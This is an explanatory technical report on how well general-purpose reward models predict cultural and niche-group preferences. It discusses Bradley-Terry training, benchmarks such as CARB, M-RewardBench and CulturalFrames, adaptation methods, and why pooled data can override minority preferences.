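# Do general-purpose reward models transfer to niche and culturally specific preferences?

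## What is a reward model, and what would it mean for one to transfer?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores outputs, such as a chatbot's answers or generated pictures, so that the ones people prefer get higher scores. Developers use the scores mainly to train other models. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this method in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then train a reward model on human preferences, and finally adjust the language model so that its answers score well. Errors in the reward model can therefore carry over into the model trained on its scores.

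Most reward models are general-purpose, meaning their developers train them on large, mixed collections of choices without targeting a particular population. But some of the people who use the product, such as shoppers in Korea or professional graphic designers, may choose differently from the average annotator. This report covers how well general-purpose models predict the choices of such groups, and what helps when they predict them badly.

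### From choices to scores

The training data is a list of comparisons, each with a prompt, two outputs, and a record of which output a person picked. In *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) built a scorer for generated images (HPS v2) from 645,090 such choices. They hired 57 contractors, most of whom ranked groups of images that different generators had made from the same prompt. A ranking of four images yields six comparisons.

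Nobody in this process writes down a score. The scores come from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of 1952, which assumes that every item has a hidden strength $p$ and that a judge picks item $i$ over item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. If we write each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$, where $r_i$ is the score, this becomes

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j).$$

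If two answers score 1.0 and 0.2, the difference is 0.8. Since $\sigma(0.8)$ is about 0.69, the model predicts a 69% chance that a person picks the first answer.

Training then compares that probability with what the person did. The Bradley-Terry loss for one pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

The loss is $-\log 0.69$, or about 0.37, if the person picked the first answer, and about 1.17 if they picked the second. If the scores had been 5.0 and 0.2 and the person had picked the second, the loss would have been about 4.8, so the loss is largest when the model is confidently wrong. Training changes the model's weights to lower the average loss over the dataset.

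The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Scores of 101.0 and 100.2 give the same 69%, so a score on its own has no fixed meaning. The usual measure of success is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the output that people preferred got the higher score. It ignores the size of the difference. Random guessing gives 50% on balanced pairs.

### Scalar models and generative judges

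The standard way to turn a language model into a scorer is to add a classification head, a small layer that converts the model's last hidden state (the list of numbers that encodes the text) into a single score. The result is called a scalar reward model. It scores each output separately, and we compare two outputs by subtracting one score from the other. HPS v2 instead computes its score from the similarity between the encoded prompt and the encoded image, but it puts two such scores through the same formula.

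A generative judge is a language model that reads the prompt and both outputs together, usually writes an assessment, and ends with "A" or "B". *Reward Auditor* (2025), a study of how reward models hold up when their inputs change, describes the usual way to still get a numerical score from such a judge, which is to use the log-probability of the letter that stands for the verdict.

Which design is more accurate depends on the test. Lambert writes that judges tend to trail scalar models, but *CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a 14-billion-parameter judge that averages 82.9% on three general benchmarks, against 79.7% for the best scalar model in the comparison, which has 70 billion parameters. Most of that lead comes from RM-Bench, where the judge scores 84.2% and the scalar model 73.8%. On RewardBench, the scalar model leads by 95.1% to 92.8%. The judge also needs more computation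 because it writes text for every pair, and its average drops to 76.8% when it must answer immediately with a single letter. These benchmarks cover chat, safety, mathematics and code, so they are weak evidence of how well either design predicts cultural preferences.

Scoring outputs separately has a drawback in principle. A rule such as "this poster wins because its lettering is legible and the other's is not" requires comparing the two posters directly, and in general the difference between two separate scores can't express it. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of choices by professional graphic designers, tests this. A small head that took both images as input reached 61.1% accuracy, against 58.3% for the best head that scored them one at a time. The gain is modest but larger than the spread between the other settings in the same experiment.

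### Fitting a model to a group

Plain fine-tuning is further training on labelled pairs from the group of interest, with the same architecture and loss. It can change all of the model's weights or only those in some layers.

An adapter is a small trainable module that developers add to a larger model without changing its original weights. A layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a large matrix $W$. The most common kind of adapter, the low-rank adapter, replaces $W$ with $W + BA$, where $B$ is tall and thin and $A$ is short and wide. Developers train only $B$ and $A$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has about 131,000 trainable numbers, or 0.8% of the matrix's 16.8 million, but it can change the layer in only 16 independent directions.

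Conditioning means giving the model an input that identifies the group. The simplest way is to put the country's name in the prompt. More complex methods convert the name into a vector that rescales the model's internal features. Without conditioning, a scalar model gives an output the same score for every group.

### What counts as transfer

Here, a reward model transfers to a group to the extent that it accurately predicts that group's choices even though such choices were rare or absent in its training data. Measuring this requires response pairs that members of the group have labelled and that the model has not been trained on.

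Overall accuracy on such a test set can overstate how well a model has learned a country's preferences. If the country's annotators agree with the international majority on 90% of pairs, a model that perfectly predicts the majority scores 90% without having learned anything about the country. It scores zero on the remaining pairs, which are the only ones that show how the country's preferences differ. The overall score therefore depends about as much on the composition of the test set as on the model, and accuracy on the disputed pairs is more informative than the average.

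### Why a model may fail on a group

The simplest reason a reward model might fail to transfer is missing knowledge. Suppose someone asks for a picture of gift money at a Chinese wedding, and one output shows a red envelope while the other shows a white one, the colour for funerals. A model that hasn't learned the custom can judge little except how polished the two pictures are, so over many such pairs its accuracy will drift towards 50%. This is a gap in knowledge rather than a difference in taste, since an annotator from another country who learned of the custom would presumably choose the red envelope too.

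More data from the same mix of users does not help a reward model when a minority wants the opposite of the majority. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot for college applicants, whose developers ask users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most users are well off and prefer other content. If 80% are well off and income fully determines the choice, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the model gives the other content a preference probability of 0.8, a score difference of about 1.39. The model then ranks the options correctly for every high-income user and incorrectly for every low-income user.

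Siththaranjan and colleagues call the user's income *hidden context* because it affects the choice but the model does not receive it. They prove that, with unlimited data and randomly drawn pairs, Bradley-Terry training on pooled choices ranks outputs by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an output beats each of the others. Each choice counts equally, regardless of how much the user gains or loses. In their example, the majority gains a little, while the low-income students lose information they need to pay for college.

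Groups can also have opposed preferences about style. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that if a large share of the preferred answers in a dataset are detailed or polite, the reward model may give more weight to detail and politeness everywhere, even where they are irrelevant. Such a model would systematically misjudge answers for a group that likes them short and blunt. The size of this effect for any real group has to be measured.

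A reward model can also fail to use context it receives. Suppose French shoppers click on a photograph of a coat in a street, while Korean shoppers click on one of the same coat against a plain wall. If the prompt names the country, a model can learn which photograph each group prefers. But it can also return the same choice whichever country the prompt names. *GeoReward* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports this collapse in a vision-language model judging advertising images for ten markets. When two countries prefer different images in a pair, such a model is always right for one country and wrong for the other.

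Each failure needs a different fix, and the pairs on which a group disagrees with the majority offer a rough way to tell the failures apart. Accuracy near 50% on those pairs suggests missing knowledge. Accuracy far below 50% suggests opposed preferences, because the model has learned the majority's preferences well and is applying them to a group that doesn't share them. To check for ignored context, one can swap the name of the country and see whether the scores change. Real groups will show a mix of these failures, so this diagnosis is only a starting point.

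### Why accuracy stops short of 100%

People disagree with each other and with their own earlier judgments, so no model can match every choice. In the test set of HPS v2 (2023), ten annotators ranked each of 400 groups of images, and individual annotators agreed with each other on 78.1% of the pairs. On the older ImageReward test set, agreement was 65.3%.

Part of that gap probably comes from the images. ImageReward's test images all come from Stable Diffusion, one family of generators, while the newer set mixes images from nine generators with real photographs. Wu and colleagues found that agreement falls when the two images come from generators of similar quality, so the ceiling depends on the image pairs as well as on the people judging them. Within their test set, agreement ranged from 61.6% for one pairing of generators to 93.1% for another.

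It is tempting to read 78.1% as the most that a model can reach, but HPS v2 itself scored 83.3% on that test set, and 65.7% on the other. Wu and colleagues explain that a model trained on many people's choices learns their average preference, from which each single annotator strays. A simple calculation shows how much room this leaves. Suppose that every annotator independently gives the group's "true" answer with probability $r$. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

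$$\text{agreement} = r^2 + (1-r)^2.$$

*TripScore* (2025), a study of travel planning, uses the three-option version of the formula to convert an agreement rate of 71.7% into a reliability of 83.9%. With two options, an agreement rate of 78.1% gives an $r$ of about 87.5%, and 65.3% gives about 77.7%. Here $r$ is how often a model that always gave the true answer would match a randomly chosen annotator. The formula treats all pairs as equally hard, but some are harder than others, which lowers the ceiling, though never below the agreement rate. Against one person's labels, the ceiling for the newer image set is therefore between 78.1% and 87.5%.

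Researchers do not always make this distinction. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) treats the 71.4% agreement among its experts as a "practical upper bound" and concludes that a model with 65.68% accuracy has closed most of the gap. By the same calculation, the bound could be as high as 83%, which would put the model about 17 points below it.

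*TASTE* estimates more carefully how well a model could do given human disagreement. Five designers judged each pair, and a randomly chosen designer sided with the panel's majority 74.1% of the time. A predictor that was right on every pair with a 5–0 or 4–1 vote, and guessed on the 3–2 splits, would reach 76.7%. The best of nine ready-made systems, HPSv2.1, a successor of HPS v2 trained on more than 640,000 comparisons, reached 54.3%. Disagreement among the designers cannot explain this shortfall of about 20 points, because both ceilings already account for it. This is a failure to transfer, though to the preferences of a profession rather than a culture.

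A further complication for niche groups is that apparent noise in pooled data may come from two groups that are each quite consistent. In the Pell Grant example, two randomly drawn users agree only 68% of the time, and no model without information about the user can exceed 80% accuracy. With income as an input, a model could reach 100%. *TASTE* checks for such factions by looking for cycles in the majority's choices, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, since disagreement between factions can produce them. Cycles appeared on 6% to 15% of prompts, depending on the criterion, compared with the 21% expected from random rankings, and *TASTE* takes this to rule out factions. The check seems too weak to support that conclusion. If three designers share one ranking and two hold the exact reverse, the majority's choices contain no cycle, yet a model of the majority would be wrong for the other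 two on every pair.

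## How well do general reward models predict the preferences of particular cultures?

The most direct test on text is CARB, the Cultural Awareness Reward modeling Benchmark, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025). It has 8,576 questions in ten languages, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. The best general-purpose models pick the right answer about three-quarters of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. How well these scores measure a model's grasp of a culture's preferences depends on where the right answers come from.

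### How CARB defines a right answer

CARB's questions fall into four domains. GPT-4o wrote the 2,080 questions on customs, such as what a visitor should do before entering a Japanese home, using facts about everyday life from the Cultural Atlas and MANGO. The 2,496 questions on values come from the World Values Survey, which polls public opinion in many countries. The 2,000 language questions draw on idioms, and the 2,000 safety questions draw on existing collections of toxic prompts. GPT-4o translated the English material into the target languages, and students corrected the results. Zhang and colleagues dropped every question that two older chatbots both got right, so the set is harder than a random sample.

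Language models also wrote the answers. To get a right answer to a question about Chinese table manners, for example, the researchers gave a strong model the question and the correct reference text. To get the three wrong answers, they gave other models a text on the same topic from a different culture, such as American or Mexican culture. They then used a text-similarity model to discard wrong answers that were close to the correct reference. Based on an appendix, they seem to have used this method only for customs and values, and let the models answer without this guidance in the other two domains.

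For customs and values, then, the label mostly reflects which reference text the model was given when it wrote the answer. People only checked the results, with three annotators reviewing 200 sets of answers per culture. The annotators were students who learned about the culture from the source material and worked from back-translations, so they may not have belonged to it. Zhang and colleagues cite agreement of over 80%, but their appendix gives 81.1% for whether the wrong answers were wrong and only 72.5% for whether the right answers were appropriate. When GPT-4 annotated the whole benchmark, the figures were 84.8% and 65.1%. If some of the doubtful "right" answers are no better than the alternatives, the most a good reward model could score is noticeably below 100%.

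A benchmark built this way mainly detects missing knowledge, such as a failure to tell a Chinese custom from a Mexican one. It provides much less evidence about preferences that conflict between cultures. The values questions come closest, because they are based on polls of a country's residents. A later section covers PRISM, a dataset of ratings by chatbot users from many countries, which is closer to what a reward model has to predict.

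### Scores by culture and domain

Zhang and colleagues tested dozens of reward models, both scalar models and generative judges. The table shows the two best judges and two of the best scalar models. Each number is the percentage of questions on which the model chose the right answer from four options.

| Questions | Qwen3-235B (judge) | GPT-4.1 (judge) | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (scalar) | INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (scalar) |
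|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 83.4 | 85.3 | 78.1 | 75.3 |
| Chinese | 81.4 | 78.3 | 74.9 | 71.9 |
| Thai | 79.8 | 78.4 | 73.6 | 68.6 |
| Vietnamese | 78.4 | 73.5 | 69.9 | 64.3 |
| Japanese | 78.1 | 76.5 | 76.6 | 73.6 |
| Russian | 78.0 | 76.9 | 71.5 | 69.9 |
| Korean | 76.4 | 77.5 | 74.0 | 73.3 |
| Spanish | 72.0 | 73.7 | 69.2 | 69.1 |
| English | 71.5 | 71.5 | 75.9 | 77.5 |
| Arabic | 69.9 | 70.4 | 67.6 | 66.9 |
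| Average | 76.5 | 75.9 | 73.0 | 71.0 |

Judges took seven of the top ten places, and the best scalar model ranked fifth. These judges date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

A model scores lower on sets of four answers than it would on pairs. The Skywork model ranks the right answer above all three others in 73.0% of CARB's sets. In the other 27.0%, it ranks at least one of the others, and possibly all three, above the right answer. Its pairwise accuracy on CARB is therefore between 73% and 91%.

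The table's rows are not fully comparable because some groups have more questions about values, the domain on which models score worst. CARB labels its cultures by language, so "English" pools the United States and Britain, "Spanish" pools Spain and Mexico, and "Arabic" pools Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Jordan. These three groups have 384 values questions each, while every other group has 192. They are also the three groups on which Qwen3-235B does worst. Suppose a model scores 55% on values and 85% on everything else. If each question counts equally, the extra values questions would lower its overall score by about 4 points. The low Arabic score is therefore weak evidence that reward models capture Arab cultures less well than German culture.

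Comparing two models within one row avoids this problem because both are tested on the same questions. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B beats Qwen3-235B by 6.0 points in English but trails it by 14.1 points in Vietnamese, a reversal that the mix of questions can't explain. So for at least some scalar models, good performance on American and British questions carries over poorly to Vietnamese ones.

The leading judges and scalar models score around 80% on safety. They score lowest on values, where their scores also vary most between cultures. The safety scores probably reflect general safety training more than cultural knowledge, since an abusive reply is bad in most places. Judges generally outperform scalar models on customs and idioms.

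Scalar models beat judges only on the English language questions. Zhang and colleagues say this is because scalar models train on pairs and so learn to separate answers that differ only slightly, while judges treat several good answers as equally good. In one of their examples, the question is how to decline a colleague's invitation to an after-work gathering. All the answers are warm and polite. The one labelled right ends with a wish to join another time, and one of those labelled wrong ends with "maybe I can join next time". It's hard to see what an American or British reader would find culturally wrong with the second answer. On questions like this, the scalar models may simply favour the style of the model that wrote the answer labelled right.

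Newer scalar models don't clearly do better at this kind of task. *CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) had seven general-purpose reward models, including three from the recent Skywork-Reward-V2 series, choose among answers to culturally sensitive questions. The chosen answers scored slightly below random picks on one benchmark, and about the same or slightly above on another, which was graded by a language model.

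### Do the models respond to cultural content or to surface features?

A reward model can pick the right answer for a bad reason, such as the answer containing the word "Chinese". To check for this, Zhang and colleagues took 100 right answers from each of the Arabic, Chinese and Spanish sets of customs questions and edited them in four ways. One edit changed the cultural content, so that an answer saying the Chinese value collectivism and close family ties now said they value individualism and personal space. The other three kept the content but deleted the name of the culture, translated the answer, or rephrased it. A sound reward model's score should change a lot after the first edit and only a little after the others.

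Reversing the cultural content moved the scores more than surface edits did in three of the ten models tested: Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B among the scalar models, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct among the judges. These three also had the highest CARB scores in their groups. In the other seven, surface edits had the larger effect. The paper's abstract describes reliance on surface features as a finding about reward models in general, but the experiment links it to the weaker ones.

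Two features of the design make the result harder to interpret. First, a Spanish answer to a Chinese question is worse for most people who would ask it, so some fall in the score is reasonable. Zhang and colleagues accept this but argue that a robust model should keep the penalty small, because some users do want a reply in another language. Second, the measure for judges is indirect: it is the probability that the model would itself have written the answer. Its rank correlation with the judge's actual verdicts ranges from 0.53 to 0.71, depending on the type of question, so a judge could fail this test and still rank the answers correctly.

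### Training a judge to write cultural criteria first

To address these failures, Zhang and colleagues propose Think-as-Locals, which trains a generative judge to write down what a good answer would look like in the relevant culture before it gives a verdict. They use reinforcement learning, in which the model judges each pair of answers several times and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely.

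The reward has two parts. An attempt earns +1 if its verdict matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. The other part measures whether the written criteria helped:

$$R_{\text{criteria}} = P(\text{right verdict} \mid \text{pair and criteria}) - P(\text{right verdict} \mid \text{pair alone}).$$

If the model gives the right verdict a probability of 0.60 without any criteria and 0.85 after writing them, the reward for the criteria is 0.25. The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), then takes all the attempts at the same pair, subtracts their average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides by their standard deviation. An attempt therefore counts as good only if its reward is above the group's average. A further penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

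The criteria reward is calculated from the judge's own probabilities, so any text that makes the right verdict more likely earns the reward, even if it describes the culture incorrectly. Nobody from the culture checks the text during training. When the researchers removed each part of the reward in turn, accuracy fell most without the ±1 for the verdict. Removing the criteria reward made the length and randomness of the outputs less stable.

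On the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB, the method raised the score of the judge Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 62.6% to 78.8%. The 14-billion-parameter version's score rose from 63.6% to 82.1%, and the 32-billion version's from 71.4% to 84.3%. After this training, all three outscored the best unadapted model in the comparison, Qwen3-235B, which scored 76.0% and has more than thirty times as many parameters as the smallest judge.

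Most of this gain seems to come from the data. The training set has 34,652 examples, of which 15,459 are left over from the construction of CARB and 11,865 come from CARE, a dataset in which native annotators rated answers to culture-specific questions. The wrong answers in the CARB examples were presumably made in the same way as those in the test, so a judge could improve by learning to recognise answers borrowed from another culture, without learning much that would help it with real users.

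A comparison with RM-R1 separates the effect of the Think-as-Locals method from that of its training data. RM-R1 is a rival judge of the same size, built on the same base model, that also reasons before it decides. It scored 54.6% on CARB as released and 75.5% after Zhang and colleagues retrained it on their own training set in a comparable setup. The retrained version scored 12.9 points above the untrained base model, and Think-as-Locals scored another 3.3 points higher. The main comparison includes no scalar model trained on the same data, so it doesn't show whether a judge needs to generate any text to get most of the benefit.

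The trained judge also did better on the test with edited answers, where its scores depended more on cultural content and less on wording than the base model's did. Surface edits affected its scores much less when it wrote its criteria first.

### A new language is not a new culture

A reward model can choose the wrong answer because it hasn't learned a culture's customs or because it is weak in a language. Suppose a visitor to Tokyo asks, in English, how much to tip a waiter. One answer recommends 20%, and the other explains that staff don't expect a tip. A reward model that has learned only American habits will prefer the first answer, even if its English is flawless. Now suppose a reward model chooses the correct solution to a multiplication problem in English but an incorrect one when the problem is translated into Hindi. That model is weak in Hindi, since the correct answer doesn't depend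 on culture.

*M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), the best-known multilingual test of reward models, measures failures like the one in Hindi. The researchers used Google Translate to translate about 2,870 items from RewardBench, a standard English benchmark of answer pairs, into 23 languages. Half of the items test reasoning, and the rest cover chat and safety. The researchers removed items that make sense only in English, such as a request for words that rhyme with "moon". They kept the English labels, assuming that the better answer in English is better everywhere.

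When the same items were translated from English, judges lost about 3 points of accuracy on average and 6 at worst. Scalar models lost more than 8 points on average and more than 13 at worst. GPT-4 Turbo stayed between 81.9% and 85.2% in all 23 languages, while the scalar model Tülu 2.5 13B ranged from 75.2% in Portuguese to 56.3% in Hindi, not far above guessing. Part of the loss comes from the translations, since accuracy rose by 1 to 3 points when the researchers replaced a weaker translation system with Google's.

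Some scalar models lost far more points on chat items than on reasoning items. URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B lost 20.8 points on chat and 6.6 on reasoning. Culture may explain the gap, since people's preferences vary more for conversation than for reasoning problems, but the benchmark can't confirm this because its chat labels are still the English ones. A model that had correctly learned what Indonesian users like would lose points wherever their preferences differ from those of the original annotators.

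Gureja and colleagues checked their labels with native speakers, who at first agreed with the English labels on 84.1% of Hindi items, 86.7% of Indonesian items and 80.0% of Spanish items. After a round of refinement, agreement rose to 94.2%, 95.3% and 98.0%. Most disagreements were on safety items, where an annotator had preferred a helpful answer to a refusal. The researchers classed these as annotation errors, discussed them with the annotators, and updated the labels to fit what the items were meant to test.

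Some of those "errors" may have been cultural preferences. In one Indonesian item from a list of disagreements, an anxious user has read that valerian root or kava can help. One answer refuses to explain how to make a home remedy, and the other gives general instructions. People who grew up with herbal medicine could reasonably prefer the instructions. If they do, the refinement replaced their preference with the benchmark's label. Gureja and colleagues acknowledge that M-RewardBench doesn't explicitly test cultural preferences, so its results aren't evidence that reward models fail to predict them.

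CARB has the opposite weakness, because it changes language and culture together. Every question about Vietnam is in Vietnamese, so when a scalar model does badly on those questions, the cause may be poor knowledge of the customs or poor comprehension of Vietnamese. Zhang and colleagues translated answers to customs questions into all ten languages. The scores shifted in every model tested, although the content hadn't changed, which suggests that language plays some part. A model built on the Chinese-developed Qwen3 was most consistent when the question was in Chinese, while two models built on Llama and Gemma leaned towards English. The researchers suspect that this reflects the mix of languages in each model's original training data.

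Testing reward models on the same custom in two languages, and on two countries in the same language, would separate the effect of language from the effect of culture. CARB has some of the questions needed, since its Spanish set covers both Spain and Mexico, but the leaderboard gives a single Spanish score.

Some evidence suggests that CARB and M-RewardBench measure different abilities. Think-as-Locals training raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's score by 16.2 points on CARB but by only 3.3 on M-RewardBench. Raw scores are a poorer guide because M-RewardBench uses pairs of responses and CARB uses sets of four. In the same three languages, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scores 90.1% on M-RewardBench and 72.6% on CARB, but 72.6% on sets of four is compatible with almost 91% on pairs, so the difference may not reflect a cultural gap.

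Zhang and colleagues also tested which benchmark better predicts the cultural quality of a chatbot's answers. In one experiment, 20 reward models each picked the best of 16 answers from each of four chatbots on three cultural tests. The rank correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the answers it picked ranged from 0.34 to 0.83 for CARB and from 0.02 to 0.41 for M-RewardBench. These figures need checking because the two appendix tables behind them list different ranks for answer quality, which shouldn't depend on the benchmark. For example, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B ranks tenth in one table and fifteenth in the other for the same chatbot and test.

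In a second experiment, the researchers trained a chatbot with each of 17 reward models. CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in the results, and M-RewardBench scores explained less than 10%. The low figure for M-RewardBench depends on a single reward model, whose listed score of 31.0% may be a mistake, since guessing would score about 50% on a test made of pairs. Without that model, going by the published scores, M-RewardBench explains about 35% of the variation on BLEnD, a test of everyday cultural knowledge, and CARB explains about 67%. CARB is still the better predictor, but skill on translated general questions seems to matter too.

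### Images

Using generated images avoids part of the language problem, because the images contain little or no text. *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* (Chang and Chen, 2026) used images from CulturalFrames, a benchmark covering ten countries: Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, Germany, India, Iran, Japan, Poland and South Africa. Four image generators produced the images from prompts about family life, greetings, etiquette, religion and important dates.

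CulturalFrames distinguishes between what a prompt states and what people from the culture would expect anyway. For example, a prompt for a Hindu wedding may not mention a sacred fire, but a picture without one can look wrong to someone who knows the ceremony. Human annotators scored the images. Chang and Chen, who quote some of the annotators' comments, describe the annotators as native, so these labels are closer to the judgment of a culture's own members than those of CARB or M-RewardBench. However, they record whether an image is culturally convincing, which isn't quite the same as whether people like it.

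Chang and Chen turned the scores into pairs in which one image had clearly done better. They dropped the closest 9% or so and kept 3,323. General-purpose scorers had mixed success in predicting the preferred image:

| Scorer | How it works | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | measures similarity between prompt and image | 52.6% |
| PickScore | learned from users' choices between images | 68.0% |
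| GPT-4o | judges the image as a general vision-language model | 72.5% |
| VQAScore | puts a question about the image to a vision-language model | 76.8% |
| Adapted model | learned from CulturalFrames pairs | 83.5% |

PickScore is the only strictly general-purpose reward model here. It judges about two-thirds of pairs correctly, so broad preferences transfer moderately well to cultural plausibility. They transferred much less well to professional design in *TASTE*, though the designers disagreed with each other on many of those pairs.

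The adapted model starts from Phi-3.5-vision, which has about 4.2 billion parameters and takes text and images. Chang and Chen give it the same instruction for every image, which is to look for authentic local details and penalise stereotypes. They use the Bradley-Terry loss to train a new scoring head, low-rank adapters, and the layer that passes visual features to the language model. Together, these make up about 7% of all parameters.

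The scoring head addresses a suspected weakness of large vision-language models, which is that small details fade as information moves through the layers. A fork where one would expect chopsticks may leave little trace in the last hidden state. The head therefore uses that last state to look back at the early visual features:

$$f = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

where $Q$ comes from the last hidden state, $K$ and $V$ come from the early features, and $d_k$ is the length of the vectors being compared. The result is a weighted average of the early features, with more weight on those that matter for the judgment. A final linear layer turns it into a score.

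This head accounts for only part of the headline gain. With an ordinary linear head, the model still reached 81.1%. Freezing the visual layer during training had a larger effect, lowering accuracy to 77.4%. Removing the cultural instruction lowered accuracy to 74.7%, but the researchers removed it only at test time. A model that has seen the same instruction in every training example may do badly without it for reasons unrelated to culture. A fair test would require training a second model without the instruction.

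The adapted model's lead over the general scorers should also be discounted somewhat. It was trained on 70% of the collection that supplied the test pairs, so it had already seen the same generators and the same kind of prompts, while the general scorers had no tuning on that collection. Chang and Chen acknowledge that this may account for part of the gap, and that filtering out the close pairs limits what the result shows about subtle cases. They don't say whether they kept all pairs from one prompt on the same side of the split. If not, the model may have seen some test prompts in training.

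The four accuracies for the adapted model and its variants all correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 545, which would fit a test set of about 15% of the pairs. None of the general scorers' accuracies do, so Chang and Chen may have tested those scorers on a different set of pairs. If so, the adapted model's 6.7-point lead over VQAScore isn't a like-for-like comparison. If the test set had 545 pairs, the margin of error on the adapted model's accuracy is about 3 points either way, and the new head got 13 more pairs right than the linear one.

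It is also unclear how much of the test is about culture. In one example, the prompt asks for a priest blessing herbs in a German country church, and the rejected image shows no church, which anyone could spot. Another asks for friends eating feijoada, a Brazilian stew of black beans, and the rejected image seems to show green peas in brown liquid, which takes some knowledge of Brazilian food to notice. If many pairs are like the church example, that would explain VQAScore's good result, because checking the image against the prompt is enough to decide them. Chang and Chen report accuracy only for all pairs together, not by type of error or by country. A scorer could therefore reach PickScore's 68% by doing well on the obvious errors and little better than guessing on the cultural ones.

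## Why might training on more broad data fail to help, or even hurt?

If a general-purpose reward model predicts a group's choices badly, training it on more comparisons can supply missing knowledge. But as the Pell Grant example showed, it doesn't help a minority that wants the opposite of what most labellers want.

### The pooled preference

Suppose that 90% of the labels for a choice between A and B come from a majority whose members pick A with probability 0.8. The other 10% come from a niche group whose members pick A with probability 0.2. The share of all labels that favour A is

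$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74.$$

If the model gives A a probability of $q$, the average Bradley-Terry loss is

$$L(q) = -0.74\log q - 0.26\log(1-q).$$

This is lowest at $q = 0.74$, a score difference of about 1.05, so the model picks A for everyone. It matches 80% of the majority's choices but only 20% of the niche group's. A model of the niche group alone would match 80% of that group's choices.

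Collecting more labels from the same mix doesn't change this. An estimate from 1,000 labels will typically be off by about 1.4 percentage points, and one from 100,000 labels by about 0.14, but both are estimates of 0.74. If the new labels come mostly from the majority, the value being estimated moves in the wrong direction, rising to 0.794 when the majority's share is 99%.

If the niche group supplies a share $w$ of the labels, the pooled probability is $0.8 - 0.6w$. This falls below 0.5, flipping the model's answer, only when the niche group supplies more than half of the labels. The threshold is half because the two groups have equally strong preferences. A niche group that picked A only 5% of the time would need to supply more than 40% of the labels, and one that picked A 40% of the time would need more than 75%.

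In principle, conditioning on the group removes the conflict. If the model receives the group $g$ as an input, its prediction becomes $\sigma(r(A,g) - r(B,g))$, and it can learn 0.8 for the majority and 0.2 for the niche group. Overall accuracy rises only from 74% to 80%, but accuracy on the niche group rises from 20% to 80%.

The user's group must also affect how the model compares the outputs, because a bonus added to every score for Korean users would cancel when one output's score is subtracted from the other's.

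### What can still go wrong with conditioning

A model with little spare capacity may not learn a separate rule for a small group. In the example above, conditioning lowers the average loss from 0.573 to 0.500. If the niche group supplied 1% of the labels instead of 10%, the reduction would be only about 0.008, and many other patterns in the data would lower the loss by more. A small adapter, or a head on top of a frozen model, might fit those patterns first and have little capacity left for the niche rule.

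Gradients from different groups can also conflict. Training adjusts each weight to lower the loss, and a group's average pull on the score difference is the gap between its true probability of choosing A and the model's prediction. When the model starts at 0.5, the majority pulls towards A with a strength of 0.3 and the niche group pulls towards B with the same strength. Multiplied by their shares of the data, the pulls are 0.27 and 0.03, so weights that serve both groups move towards the majority's preference. When the prediction reaches 0.74, the weighted pulls cancel, and this choice no longer changes those shared weights. After that, only weights that respond to which group is choosing can improve the fit.

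The third problem is swamping, where a large dataset supplies so many of the updates that the model barely learns from a small one. If 1% of the pairs come from the niche group and each training step uses 64 random pairs, just over half of the steps include no niche pairs. Developers often stop training when the average loss levels off, which could happen before the model has learned much about the niche group's preferences.

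All three can cause dataset interference, where training on one dataset reduces accuracy on another. How large the loss is, and whether the benefits of shared knowledge outweigh it, are empirical questions.

### Early evidence of interference

Two studies from 2023 are mainly of historical interest because both used models that are weak by current standards. *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment* (Zeng, Dai et al., 2023) fine-tuned five reward models from Pythia-1.4B, an open language model with 1.4 billion parameters, each on a different dataset. Two datasets contained chatbot answers that annotators had compared, one for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. The others covered summaries, answers to questions researched on the web, and conversations with an open-source assistant.

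The researchers then tested each model on all five datasets and found that fine-tuning on one dataset could lower accuracy on the others below the starting model's. On the harmlessness test set, the score distribution of the model trained on harmlessness shifted one way from the starting model's, while those of the other four models shifted the other way.

Some of this conflict is in the data itself. Annotators may prefer a detailed answer to a dangerous request when judging helpfulness and reject it when judging harmlessness. But a model trained only on summaries may get worse at judging conversations because the new training overwrites what it learned earlier, even if both groups of annotators have the same preferences. The experiment also used one training dataset at a time, so it shows the harm from leaving a dataset out, not what would happen if a developer kept the niche data and added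 broad data to it.

Zeng and colleagues also discuss pooling. When developers simply mix datasets, each one's weight in the loss equals its share of the examples, and the model tends to drift towards the preferences of the largest. Their remedy, MORE (multi-objective reward learning), chooses new weights $\lambda_i$ at each step to make the combined gradient as small as possible:

$$\lambda = \arg\min_{\lambda}\Big\|\sum_i \lambda_i g_i\Big\|^2, \qquad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1,\quad \lambda_i \ge 0.$$

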